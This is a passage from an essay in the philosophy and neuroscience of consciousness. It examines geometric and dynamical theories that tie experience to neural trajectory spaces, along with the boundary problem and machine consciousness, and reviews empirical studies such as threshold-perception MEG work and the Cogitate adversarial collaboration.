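Swapping labels can't turn one pattern into the other. Both readings satisfy Chalmers's counterfactuals, and Shagrir infers that if computation is enough for a mind, one physical system could have two minds at once. Chalmers accepts this possibility and suggests ascribing a mind to a system together with a computation. One could instead use all three bands and ignore the coarser readings, but Shagrir considers it ad hoc to reserve minds for the most detailed description, because a person would then no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two. That solution is also incompatible with Dynamical Emergence Theory, which places the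 contents of experience in coarse macrostates.

When the variables are of different kinds, the distances between trajectories also depend on the choice of units. Suppose a theorist records one neuron's voltage and its calcium level, and four trajectories form the corners of a square with sides of length 1. As in the earlier square, a loop lasts from a threshold of 1 to about 1.41. If the theorist expresses calcium in a unit half the size, every number on that axis doubles, the square becomes a rectangle, and the loop lasts only from 2 to about 2.24. With a unit a tenth of the original size, the loop lasts from 10 to about 10.05, and an analyst would probably dismiss it as noise.

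Fekete and colleagues look for holes at every distance threshold, so they don't have to choose one, and enlarging all distances equally doesn't change the shape. But stretching one axis relative to another can change it. They could use the dynamics to set the relative scale of the axes, by treating a change in voltage and a change in calcium as equal if they have equally large effects on later activity. This seems the right approach, but the scale will depend on how much later the effects are measured. A change in voltage may have a large effect over the next few milliseconds, whereas a change in calcium may matter more over several seconds.

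The duration of the trajectories can therefore affect the result by changing the distances or by changing the shape directly. The figure of eight, for example, has two loops as a set of states but only one as a set of short trajectories. Fekete and colleagues allow for using several durations at once, but they would then have to explain how several spaces determine one experience.

Comparisons between conditions can tolerate some of these choices. Moyal and Edelman acknowledge that a scientist's search for macrostates starts from "an externally made choice of observations", and that their measures depend on the length of the time window. They propose using the values only to compare conditions. If the conditions rank the same across many windows and instruments, the choice of window and instrument hardly matters for the comparison. But a stable ranking is not enough to establish that an experience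 is identical to a trajectory. A state indicator function that fits its labels is not enough either, because two such functions can have level sets of different shapes.

### Subsystems, added parts and groups

Even if everyone agreed on the variables and the distances, a theorist would still have to say which collection of elements has the experience. Fekete and colleagues call this the boundary problem, and it takes three forms:

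- A brain without one particular neuron has almost the same dynamics as the whole brain. If a measure of consciousness gives the whole a high score, it will give the smaller collection a high score too, and likewise many others. Even ten neurons form 1,023 different collections.
- A brain together with a wristwatch also contains all the activity that earned the brain its score. The same problem makes it hard to say whether the body contributes to experience or is as irrelevant as the watch.
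- Two conscious people form a larger system, which may get a high score as well. Fekete and colleagues call this the hive mind problem.

Edelman and Fekete first tried to show that the problem does not arise. When a choir sings a symphony, the sopranos sing too, and nobody has to choose between them and the choir. Similarly, they argue, every group of neurons takes part in the experience, but the groups are not extra selves, because only an outside observer picks them out while they remain connected to the rest. But an outside observer can pick out the whole brain in the same way. Edelman and Fekete object to integrated information theory's claim that only certain systems can "be considered" single entities by asking "Considered by whom?", and the same question applies to their own preference for the whole.

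In 2016 Fekete and colleagues looked for a test instead. They first considered measuring consciousness in every collection of elements and looking for peaks. An ordinary brain might have one peak covering most of it. A split brain, in which surgeons have cut the connections between the hemispheres, might have two. They called this method ad hoc. It would also be hard to trust in unfamiliar cases, because nobody can independently check how many minds there are.

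They prefer to look for **systemic properties**, which belong to a system as a whole. The test runs as follows:

1. Divide the system into two parts, and remove from each part's equations every term that refers to the other.
2. Combine the results for the two separated parts, and compare them with the result for the intact system.
3. Repeat this for every possible division. If each one makes a difference, the property is "conjoint".
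4. Check whether the system is itself such a part of anything larger. If it is not, the property is systemic.

If consciousness depends on a systemic property, a brain minus one of its neurons is not a second mind, because it fails step 4. Adding a wristwatch to the brain changes nothing, so the watch is not part of the mind. Two people cannot form a hive mind while each remains a whole.

### Ten unconnected clocks

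The outcome depends on how one combines the results in step 2. Fekete and colleagues say one can either add the numbers for the two parts or run the separated parts side by side and measure their joint trajectories. They recommend the second method for properties of trajectory spaces.

Ten clocks with no connections between them show why this matters. Each has one hand, which turns at a steady rate and can start anywhere. A one-minute trajectory depends only on where the hand starts, so the trajectory space of one clock is a circle, with one piece and one loop. Its Betti numbers sum to 2. For two clocks the space is the surface of a doughnut, with one piece, two loops and one cavity, which sum to 4. Each further clock doubles the sum:

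| Clocks | Sum of Betti numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

The space for all ten clocks is a ten-dimensional torus, whose Betti numbers sum to 1,024. Two groups of five give a total of only 64, one clock and nine give 2 + 512 = 514, and no other division gives 1,024 either. This version of the test therefore counts ten unrelated clocks as a unity. Adding an eleventh clock raises the sum to 2,048, which makes the ten part of a larger unity, and only all the clocks in the world together would count as a true whole. Comparing the Betti numbers one at a time does not help, because each group's space has one piece, which makes two in total, while the joint space has only one.

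Running the groups side by side gives the right answer, which is that the clocks are not a unity. Five clocks on one table and five on another still trace out the whole ten-dimensional torus, so the sum is 1,024 before and after the division. No other division changes the sum either.

The second version can also detect a real connection. Two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam can influence each other through it until they swing in step. The position of one then determines the position of the other, so their joint trajectories form a circle, with a sum of 2. If the clocks run separately, the trajectories form a doughnut, with a sum of 4. The connection changes the sum, so the clocks count as a unity. But the connection simplifies the space, whereas Fekete and colleagues expect the connections in a brain to add structure in higher dimensions, perhaps at the expense of structure in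 lower ones.

This version still requires care in specifying normal conditions. Suppose a shopkeeper always sets ten unconnected clocks to the same time. Their joint trajectories then form a single circle. If the theorist divides the clocks into two groups and lets each group start at any time, the joint trajectories form a doughnut, and the theorist wrongly concludes that the clocks are a unity. To avoid this error, the theorist has to keep both groups set to the same time. Similarly, activity in two unconnected brain areas may rise and fall together because both respond to the same flashing light. A fair test would have to keep the light while removing any influence of one area on the other.

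Fekete and colleagues raise a related problem about bees. To find out whether a swarm has a mind of its own, an experimenter has to cut the interaction between one bee and the rest. If the other bees are inputs in the model, the experimenter could replace them with holograms of recorded dances, which look the same to the bee but don't respond to it. If their pheromones are part of the bee's own equations, the experimenter would have to disable the bee's pheromone receptors and glands instead. The two tests may give different answers.

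Disabling part of a brain to test its role can destroy what the test is supposed to measure. Temporarily switching off the cerebellum might show whether it contributes to experience. But switching off the brain stem would be catastrophic, and wouldn't show whether the brain stem contributes to experience or only keeps the rest of the brain working.

The test also treats any difference in the results the same, whatever its size. A very weak connection may leave the number of holes unchanged but could slightly change a finer measure, such as how long each hole persists. Since almost everything has some slight effect on everything else, a strict test with a fine measure could count a person as part of the room she sits in. Ignoring differences below some threshold would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

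Fekete and colleagues hypothesize that brains have a systemic property of the kind they need, but they admit that they cannot give a concrete example of a system that provably has one. They say that a systemic property inherits "whatever intrinsic credentials the dynamics possesses". I take this to mean that the test can show objectively whether a set of variables forms a whole, but only after someone has chosen the variables.

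### The exclusion rule

Integrated information theory implies that a group of unconnected clocks has no experience, because cutting between them loses no information and Φ for the group is therefore zero. When collections overlap, the theory's exclusion rule assigns an experience only to the one with the highest Φ. For example, if Φ is 10 for a woman's brain, 9.9 for her brain without one neuron and 0.5 for her brain together with her friend's, only her whole brain is conscious. The rule also selects a grain, because a theorist can calculate Φ for neurons or columns of neurons, and for milliseconds or seconds, and keep the highest value. The geometric theory has no comparable rule for choosing a collection or a grain.

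This is an advantage, but Fekete and colleagues point out that two very different grains might tie for the highest Φ. They also note that the theory treats elements as having discrete states, so the result may depend on how many states the theorist allows and where the thresholds between them lie. They want a proof that one description of a given architecture gives the highest Φ whatever state the system is in. Nobody can supply that proof while Φ remains so hard to calculate.

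The exclusion rule can also turn a tiny physical change into a large mental one. Suppose surgeons gradually wire two brains together. Each has a Φ of 10, and Φ for the pair slowly rises from 9.9 to 10.1. As it passes 10, two minds vanish and one replaces them, though no sudden change would be noticeable in the activity. Fekete and colleagues consider a similar case, adapted from Eric Schwitzgebel, as a challenge to their own account. They reply that the separate minds would gradually lose their independence as the larger one formed. That is more believable, but under their definition something either is a part or is not, so they would need a measure of *how much* each division matters to describe a gradual change.

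### Whether digital computers lack intrinsic states

In *The (lack of) mental life of some machines*, Fekete and Edelman conclude that a digital computer simulating a network of neurons only partly corresponds to that network. They use an argument from continuous time against experience in such machines. They also argue that the computer's symbols are conventional, a point that Moyal and colleagues repeat, because engineers decide which voltages stand for 0 and 1. The symbols therefore belong to the engineers' description, not to the machine, and cannot meet the requirement of Inherence.

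This argument leaves out the circuit's own dynamics. A typical memory cell uses feedback to hold its voltage near one of two levels. The circuit reverses small changes caused by noise, and only a strong signal can switch the voltage to the other level. The two levels are strong candidates for macrostates because they last a long time and the dynamics preserve the boundary between them. Only the names "0" and "1" are conventional. Neuroscientists also name the states they find in brains, and no one takes this as evidence that the states are not intrinsic. It also doesn't matter that engineers designed the cell to behave this way, because it does so whether or not anyone is observing it.

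Fekete and Edelman's conclusion is more plausible for whole numbers than for single symbols. Suppose eight memory cells store the voltage of a simulated neuron as a number from 0 to 255. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so a very small change in voltage changes all eight cells. Going from 128 to 0 changes only one. If the distance between two states of the machine is the number of cells that differ, similar states of the simulated brain can be far apart in the machine, and the two trajectory spaces will have different shapes. On the geometric theory, the computer would then not have the brain's experiences.

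A defender of the computer could propose another distance. The machine's adding circuits always turn 127 into 128 when they add 1, so in that respect the two are neighbours under its own dynamics. Neither the geometric theory nor Dynamical Emergence Theory has settled which distance the dynamics justify, so it is unclear whether this is enough. Even if the shapes differ, it follows only that the computer lacks *the brain's* experiences. Moyal and colleagues hold that Inherence and Structure are sufficient for some degree of experience, so a machine with its own stable macrostates might have experiences unlike those of the brain it simulates.

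Moyal and colleagues also accept multiple realizability, the view that systems made of different materials can have the same experiences. They mention a biological and an artificial group of neurons that follow identical rules for moving between states. If the macrostates of the two groups are isomorphic, both should be capable of the same qualia. A digital computer whose macrostates followed those rules would seem to be capable of those qualia too.

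Dynamical Emergence Theory defines a system as a set of variables that change in continuous time according to differential equations. Requiring analog hardware on these grounds would not exclude digital computers, because their voltages also fit the definition. A digital computer moves in steps only when its voltages are grouped into two levels, and the theory groups brain activity in much the same way.

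Even if these objections are right, accurately simulating a conscious brain doesn't by itself give a computer that brain's experiences. According to Dynamical Emergence Theory, any experiences the computer has depend on the macrostates of its circuits, and the same program could produce different macrostates on differently built machines.

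## What recordings show about neural trajectories and conscious perception

Researchers can test whether neural trajectories vary with experience without first agreeing on which description of the brain is intrinsic. They can choose a set of sensors and a time step, record people who report what they see, and check whether the trajectories differ when the reports do. Some studies compare single moments of perception in people who stay awake throughout. Others compare wakefulness with sleep, anaesthesia or brain injury.

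### One faint pattern, seen and unseen

A bright picture and a dim one may produce different trajectories because of the light rather than the experience. Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, avoided this problem by showing eleven participants the same faint patch of stripes many times. The patch tilted left or right and had a contrast of 1 per cent. It stayed on the screen for 33 to 67 milliseconds, a duration chosen for each person so that they would see it about half the time. After a blank screen of 3 to 6 seconds, participants reported which way the patch had tilted, guessing if necessary, and whether they had seen it.

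Participants reported seeing the stimulus on 48.9 per cent of trials, and on those trials they identified its tilt correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. When they denied seeing it, they still got the tilt right 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The researchers recorded MEG from 273 sensors, kept only activity slower than five cycles a second, and reduced it to five principal components, so each trial became a path through a five-dimensional space. On seen trials, the path sped up sharply once the patch appeared, moved fastest after about 400 milliseconds, and returned to its earlier speed after about a second. On unseen trials, it stayed closer to its starting point. The two paths were furthest apart 500 to 750 milliseconds after the patch appeared, long after it had disappeared.

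Baria and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into labelled groups, on some of each person's trials and tested it on the others. It did best at 700 milliseconds, when it sorted 80 per cent of trials correctly into seen and unseen, with individual results ranging from 68 to 90 per cent. This is good evidence that a classifier can predict whether a new trial was seen or unseen, but only for a person whose other trials it was trained on.

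The strength of the activity does not explain the result. A state can be described by an arrow from the origin, with the arrow's length representing the strength of the activity. The arrows to (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way but have lengths of 5 and 10, while the arrows to (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same length but point in different directions. The classifier succeeded when it had only the directions and failed when it had only the lengths. The epileptic patient's macrostates, by contrast, depended largely on how strong the oscillations were.

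However, the paths already differed before the patch appeared. The classifier beat chance up to 1.8 seconds beforehand, although in the final second before the patch appeared the effect was clear in only five of the eleven people. This early difference can help predict whether someone will see the patch, but it cannot be the experience of seeing it. Baria and colleagues suggest that it may reflect attention, expectation or spontaneous fluctuations, any of which could affect whether the person sees the patch. The same condition may continue after the patch appears and account for some of the later difference.

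The study provides much less evidence about the particular contents of experience. Left and right tilts must have looked different to people who could tell them apart almost every time, yet their trajectories were very similar, and a classifier could separate them only briefly. Defenders of the geometric theory could fairly reply that two faint striped patches on a grey screen are similar experiences, so their trajectories should lie close together. The result would then be consistent with the theory but wouldn't give it much support.

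On unseen trials, the classifier could not decode the tilt at all, even though the participants' guesses show that their brains had some information about it. So a content may be in the brain even when a classifier can't decode it from a recording.

### Stable or fast-changing activity

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with the finding that conscious perception goes with a sudden acceleration. In *Cortical activity is more stable when sensory stimuli are consciously perceived*, Schurger, Sarigiannidis and colleagues (2015) recorded MEG and EEG while people watched stimuli at the threshold of visibility. They measured how much the pattern of activity changed within each trial and found that it was steadier when people reported seeing the stimulus. They could classify individual trials as seen or unseen from stability alone, and differences in signal strength could not account for this.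 They suggest that conscious perception may involve a brief stabilisation of widespread networks, similar to a decision made across the whole brain.

*Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* (Salti, Monto and colleagues, 2015) reported a seemingly opposite result. According to Baria and colleagues, a decoder trained to read a stimulus's location from activity at one moment worked less well at other moments if people had seen the stimulus than if they hadn't. This suggests that the pattern of activity changed faster on seen trials.

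Baria and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between slow and fast activity. In their own recordings, slow activity sped up on seen trials, while activity between 5 and 30 cycles a second became steadier. Both earlier studies had analysed slow and fast activity together. Fast activity covers more distance per second, so it largely determines any measure of speed, but a decoder trained on both relies mainly on slow activity.

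The explanation is plausible, but it makes it harder to identify an experience with *the* trajectory, because the same brain looks stable or unstable depending on which frequencies the analyst keeps and what they measure. Baria and colleagues prefer the slow activity because it best separates seen from unseen trials, but that does not make it intrinsically the right choice.

Seen trials also resembled one another more. Baria and colleagues multiplied the spread of the trials along the five components to get a volume, which fell by 48 per cent on seen trials and by 18 per cent on unseen trials with correct answers. The paths themselves changed less than these percentages suggest, because a fall of about 12 per cent in the spread along each component reduces the volume by 48 per cent. The decrease fits the claim of correspondence, since similar experiences should have similar trajectories.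 But it would also occur if people attended more consistently on the trials when they saw the patch.

### Neural distances and rated similarity

A stronger test of correspondence is whether distances between patterns of neural activity match people's judgements of how alike things look or sound. In this test, called representational similarity analysis, neuroscientists measure the distance between the neural responses to each pair of stimuli, collect similarity ratings for the same pairs, and correlate the two lists.

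In *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, Smith (2026) reviews such work and concludes that, across several senses, distances between neural responses often track judgements of similarity. In visual cortex, distances between responses to colours correspond to how alike the colours look. Two notes an octave apart sound alike despite their different frequencies, and Smith interprets activity in auditory cortex as following a cyclic path that reflects this.

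The review contains no new data. Smith offers a framework for existing findings, in which conscious processing occupies a restricted region within the low-dimensional surface where brain activity tends to lie. The region's shape and the transitions the brain can make within it matter more than the strength of the activity. Smith avoids proposing a theory of consciousness, so the framework describes where conscious activity lies without assigning a particular experience to each point.

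Of all the human evidence, these correlations come closest to supporting correspondence, but they don't establish an isomorphism, because the distances in two structures can correlate perfectly even when the structures have different shapes. Suppose people rate the differences among three hues as 3, 4 and 5, and the corresponding neural distances are 10, 11 and 12. The two lists correlate perfectly because each increases in equal steps, but a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle, while one with sides of 10, 11 and 12 is nearly equilateral.

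Another problem is that two similar shapes send similar signals from the eye, so the neural responses to them would probably be close together even in someone who saw neither. Experimenters could test this by showing the same stimuli at the threshold of visibility. If the geometry of the responses reflects experience, it should match the ratings better when participants see the stimuli than when they don't.

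Interventions avoid some of these difficulties. Smith notes that electrically stimulating a patient's brain during surgery can cause a specific perceptual experience or stop one, depending on the place and time. Activity at the site, or its effects elsewhere, must therefore contribute to the experience. But stimulating one site does not test whether the distances between trajectories match the differences between experiences.

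### The Cogitate study

Unlike the threshold experiments, those of the Cogitate collaboration used pictures that everybody could see. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, brought together supporters of two rival theories, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, who agreed in advance which results would count against each. Global workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central role. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

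Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans (which track blood oxygen), 102 had MEG, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. They saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes from three angles, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials they looked for two particular items, such as one face and one object, so that the letters in that block were irrelevant to the task.

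| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of content | Mainly the back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex as well | Category in both places, but orientation almost only at the back |
| Duration of activity | As long as the experience | Brief prefrontal bursts when a picture appears and disappears | Lasting activity at some sites at the back, but no predicted prefrontal burst at disappearance |
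| Synchrony between areas | Lasting, within the back of the cortex | Brief, between prefrontal cortex and areas selective for the category | No lasting synchrony; brief prefrontal links on some measures but not on the main one |

A classifier using signals from electrodes at the back of the cortex could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy for roughly as long as the picture was visible. Using signals from prefrontal electrodes, it reached about 70 per cent, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Adding the prefrontal signals to those from the back did not improve accuracy. All three methods could also use signals from the back of the cortex to identify which way a face was looking. In prefrontal cortex, only MEG gave a result above chance, 35 per cent against 33, and it may have picked up signals from further back.

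Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain picked up lasting activity that tracked how long a picture stayed on the screen, including 8 of the 53 that were selective for faces. In prefrontal cortex, none of 655 electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although many responded when the picture appeared. A further search found one electrode with a similar pattern, but its bursts came too early.

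Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing burst when a picture disappeared as the most serious problem for global workspace theory, because people notice the change to a blank screen. The theory also has to explain why prefrontal activity carried no detectable information about which individual face or object people saw. For integrated information theory, the most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to this prediction, so poor coverage might explain part of the result. But the predicted synchrony was also missing from the MEG recordings, which cover the whole head.

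Information about a picture's category and about which particular object it showed lasted while the picture was visible. Information about the direction of a face faded after half a second, even when the face remained on the screen for a second and a half. People presumably kept experiencing the face as turned to one side. Under Dynamical Emergence Theory, the brain should stay in a macrostate for as long as the experience lasts, which fits the results for category and object but not the result for direction.

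A defender of a single-trajectory theory could say that the direction persisted in activity the electrodes missed, which is possible given how few sites showed lasting activity of any kind. Global workspace theorists instead think the brain can hold information silently between updates while the experience continues. If they are right, an experience can continue without activity that carries its content from moment to moment, which a single-trajectory theory cannot easily allow.

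The Cogitate results support prediction for some contents, give mixed evidence about correspondence, and do not test identity. Ferrante and colleagues tested the theories' predictions about where and when activity occurs, but not their mathematical cores, so supporters of integrated information theory could change the predicted location and keep Φ. The results also do not establish whether experience depends on activity or on causal structure.

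### Information that an experimenter can decode

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against the "decoder's dictum", the claim that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, the brain itself represents that information. A classifier will use any difference between two conditions that helps separate them, and researchers seldom know which difference it has used.

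Their main example is the decoding of tilted stripes from fMRI of the primary visual cortex. Cells there are grouped into orientation domains, but each voxel, the smallest volume the scanner measures, is too large to resolve them, so it is unclear why the decoding works.

One proposal is that the voxels sample the domains unevenly. Suppose a voxel contains 1,010 cells that prefer left tilts and 990 that prefer right tilts. Each cell contributes 10 units of signal for its preferred tilt and 5 for the other, so the voxel's total is 15,050 for a left tilt and 14,950 for a right one. A classifier can combine many such differences to identify the tilt reliably. The imbalance depends on where the scanner's grid happened to fall. If the patient's head had been a millimetre to one side, the voxel would have contained a different mixture of cells, although nothing in the brain would have changed.

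Other possible explanations are large-scale biases in how the cortex maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that classifiers decode motion better from the primary visual cortex than from area MT+, even though most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex do. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore mislead us about which one specialises in motion. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, De Brigard likewise rejects the claim that these methods reveal which patterns of activity represent which categories.

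The brain can also use information that is not part of experience. In the threshold experiment, participants used information about the tilt to guess it correctly more often than chance while denying that they had seen anything. Even if some activity were both used by the brain and always present when a person saw red, it might be a cause or an effect of the experience rather than the experience itself.

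Supporters of integrated information theory accept a version of this point. They did not treat the Cogitate decoding test as critical to their theory, because they hold that what an outside observer can decode differs from what a system specifies for itself. Fekete and Edelman must be equally cautious about decoding, because they require structure to be intrinsic. To show that the brain uses the distances between trajectories, as Paßler and Doerig require, an experimenter would have to change those distances and see whether people's judgements changed to match.

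### Report, attention and the strength of the signal

Brain activity that accompanies a report of seeing something may come from preparing the report. It may also come from attention, since people notice more when they are alert and looking in the right place, and attention itself affects brain activity. A stimulus of constant strength may also produce a stronger internal signal on some trials than on others.

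Baria and colleagues kept the stimulus constant, but participants had to judge and remember it on every trial. They think the steady pattern late in each trial may reflect participants holding their answers in memory until the questions appeared. To check whether the decoding merely reflected better performance on seen trials, they repeated it with correct trials only and got nearly the same result.

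That check does not fully equate the trials. On a simple model, people who got 62 per cent right without seeing the patch knew the tilt on 24 per cent of those trials and guessed on the rest, getting half of the guesses right. Lucky guesses would then make up 38 of every 62 correct answers, but they would be rare on seen trials. The brain therefore had better information on the seen trials even when the answers were equally correct. People may also have said "unseen" when they had a faint experience that they did not trust.

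The Cogitate design largely avoids the problems with report. Participants never had to report a picture's orientation or duration, and the researchers looked for category information that generalised between blocks in which that category was relevant to the task and blocks in which it was not. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures. But because every picture was visible, the design cannot separate experiencing a face from processing one. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and reply that they aimed to test whether the activity each theory requires is present when people are certainly conscious. Such a test is well suited to refuting a claim that some activity is necessary for consciousness, but not to showing that the activity is sufficient.

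No-report experiments are meant to combine the advantages of both designs. The stimulus stays constant while the experience changes, and researchers infer the change from a bodily sign. In binocular rivalry, for instance, if the two images move in opposite directions, viewers' eyes tend to follow the one they currently see. According to Smith, activity at the back of the cortex often tracks what people see even without reports, while frontal activity seems more closely related to the task.

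*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews recordings from electrodes inside the skull and finds that areas on the side and underside of the visual cortex respond even when people are not preparing a report. Studies conflict on whether these responses follow the experience or the physical features of the stimulus. Researchers also have not settled how far early prefrontal responses reflect preparation for a report.

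Using eye movements instead of button presses reduces the confusion between experiencing something and reporting it, but does not eliminate it. Viewers may still notice the change and think about it, and researchers still have to compare the eye movements with reports to establish that the movements indicate experience.

### Sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

To test measures of global states, researchers usually have to rely on behaviour, a diagnosis or what people say after they wake up.

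*Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* treats the approach to sleep as a trajectory. A bifurcation is a point at which a gradual change in conditions produces an abrupt change in behaviour, as when a ruler bends under increasing pressure and then buckles. The trajectory runs through a space whose axes are features of the EEG, such as the relative power in each frequency band, measured in standard deviations. The distance to sleep is the straight-line distance from the current position to the position at sleep onset. If only two features differ from their values at sleep onset, by 3 and 4 standard deviations, the distance is 5. The paper uses the trajectory to predict sleep, not whether the sleeper is experiencing anything.

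Schurger and colleagues first used their measure of stability to compare seen and unseen stimuli, then applied it to EEG from patients with disorders of consciousness who were listening to sounds. The results varied with the patients' diagnosed level of consciousness. A single measure rarely distinguishes both particular percepts and global states of consciousness. Perhaps both depend on the same kind of stability, although sleepiness or hearing damage could also alter a patient's responses to sound.

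In one large-scale fMRI study that Neuroscience News describes, Demertzi and colleagues tracked coordination among 42 brain regions in 47 healthy people and 112 brain-injured patients scanned at four sites. Activity moved among four recurring patterns. A complex pattern with coordination across long distances occurred more often in healthy people, while one with little coordination was most apparent in patients who opened their eyes but made no voluntary movements. These patterns resemble the macrostates of Dynamical Emergence Theory. How often each occurs helps to distinguish groups of patients, but four patterns are far too few to match the contents of anyone's experience.

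Other researchers disturb the brain and record how it responds. The perturbational complexity index measures the EEG response to a magnetic pulse applied to the scalp. It is high only when the response both spreads widely and differs from place to place. According to Smith's review, the index reliably separates wakefulness and dreaming from deep non-REM sleep and general anaesthesia.

The index groups dreaming with wakefulness, which is stronger evidence that it can predict experience than if it only separated awake from anaesthetised subjects. The primate dye-imaging study did not include a comparison with dreaming.

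The pulse also sends the brain along a trajectory it would not otherwise have followed. In this respect the index is more like representational capacity, which depends on what a brain could do, than like the measures of seen and unseen trials, which use only activity that occurred. This does not establish that unrealised trajectories contribute to experience, because the connections that shape the response to the pulse also shape the brain's ordinary activity, and the experience may depend on that activity alone.

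Smith also notes that activity in unconscious states can be either too restricted, repeating a few stereotyped patterns, or too fragmented to stay coherent. The number of dimensions alone is therefore an unreliable guide to consciousness, because activity in an epileptic seizure can have few dimensions but lack the structure of conscious activity. A classifying function that put every unconscious state at one end of a scale might predict well but hide the differences between those states.

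Smith reports that some patients who hardly respond to anything have complex responses to the pulse. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it, or the index may be detecting a healthy network that is not producing any experience. Correspondence predicts that they are conscious, but only patients who recover and remember the period could provide direct evidence of this.

### Level sets in human recordings

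No published study appears to have applied Fekete's full procedure to brain recordings from people who also reported their experiences. Some human studies have used parts of the same mathematics for other purposes. *Self-reflection, sense of agency, and underlying neural correlates*, a pilot study, uses Takens's theorem to turn an EEG signal into a cloud of points, then applies persistent homology to it. This gives the shape of a single stretch of activity, not of the whole trajectory space.

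Recordings like those of Baria and colleagues would suit a first attempt. With five components sampled ten times a second, a one-second trial becomes a point with 50 coordinates, and each trial already has a report. Since seen trials lie closer together than unseen ones, any loops among the seen trials would tend to appear and disappear at smaller thresholds, so the analyst would have to rescale the two sets before comparing how long features last. The analyst would also have to exclude activity before the stimulus, or the function might detect attention instead.

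*An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes the combined MEG and EEG recordings that the Cogitate project has released. These recordings could not be used to compare seen with unseen stimuli, but they could show whether faces and objects form separate clusters of trajectories. For MEG, the Cogitate researchers settled their methods using data from 32 people, then tested those methods on data from 65 others. Dividing participants this way would also help with the circularity in the primate work.
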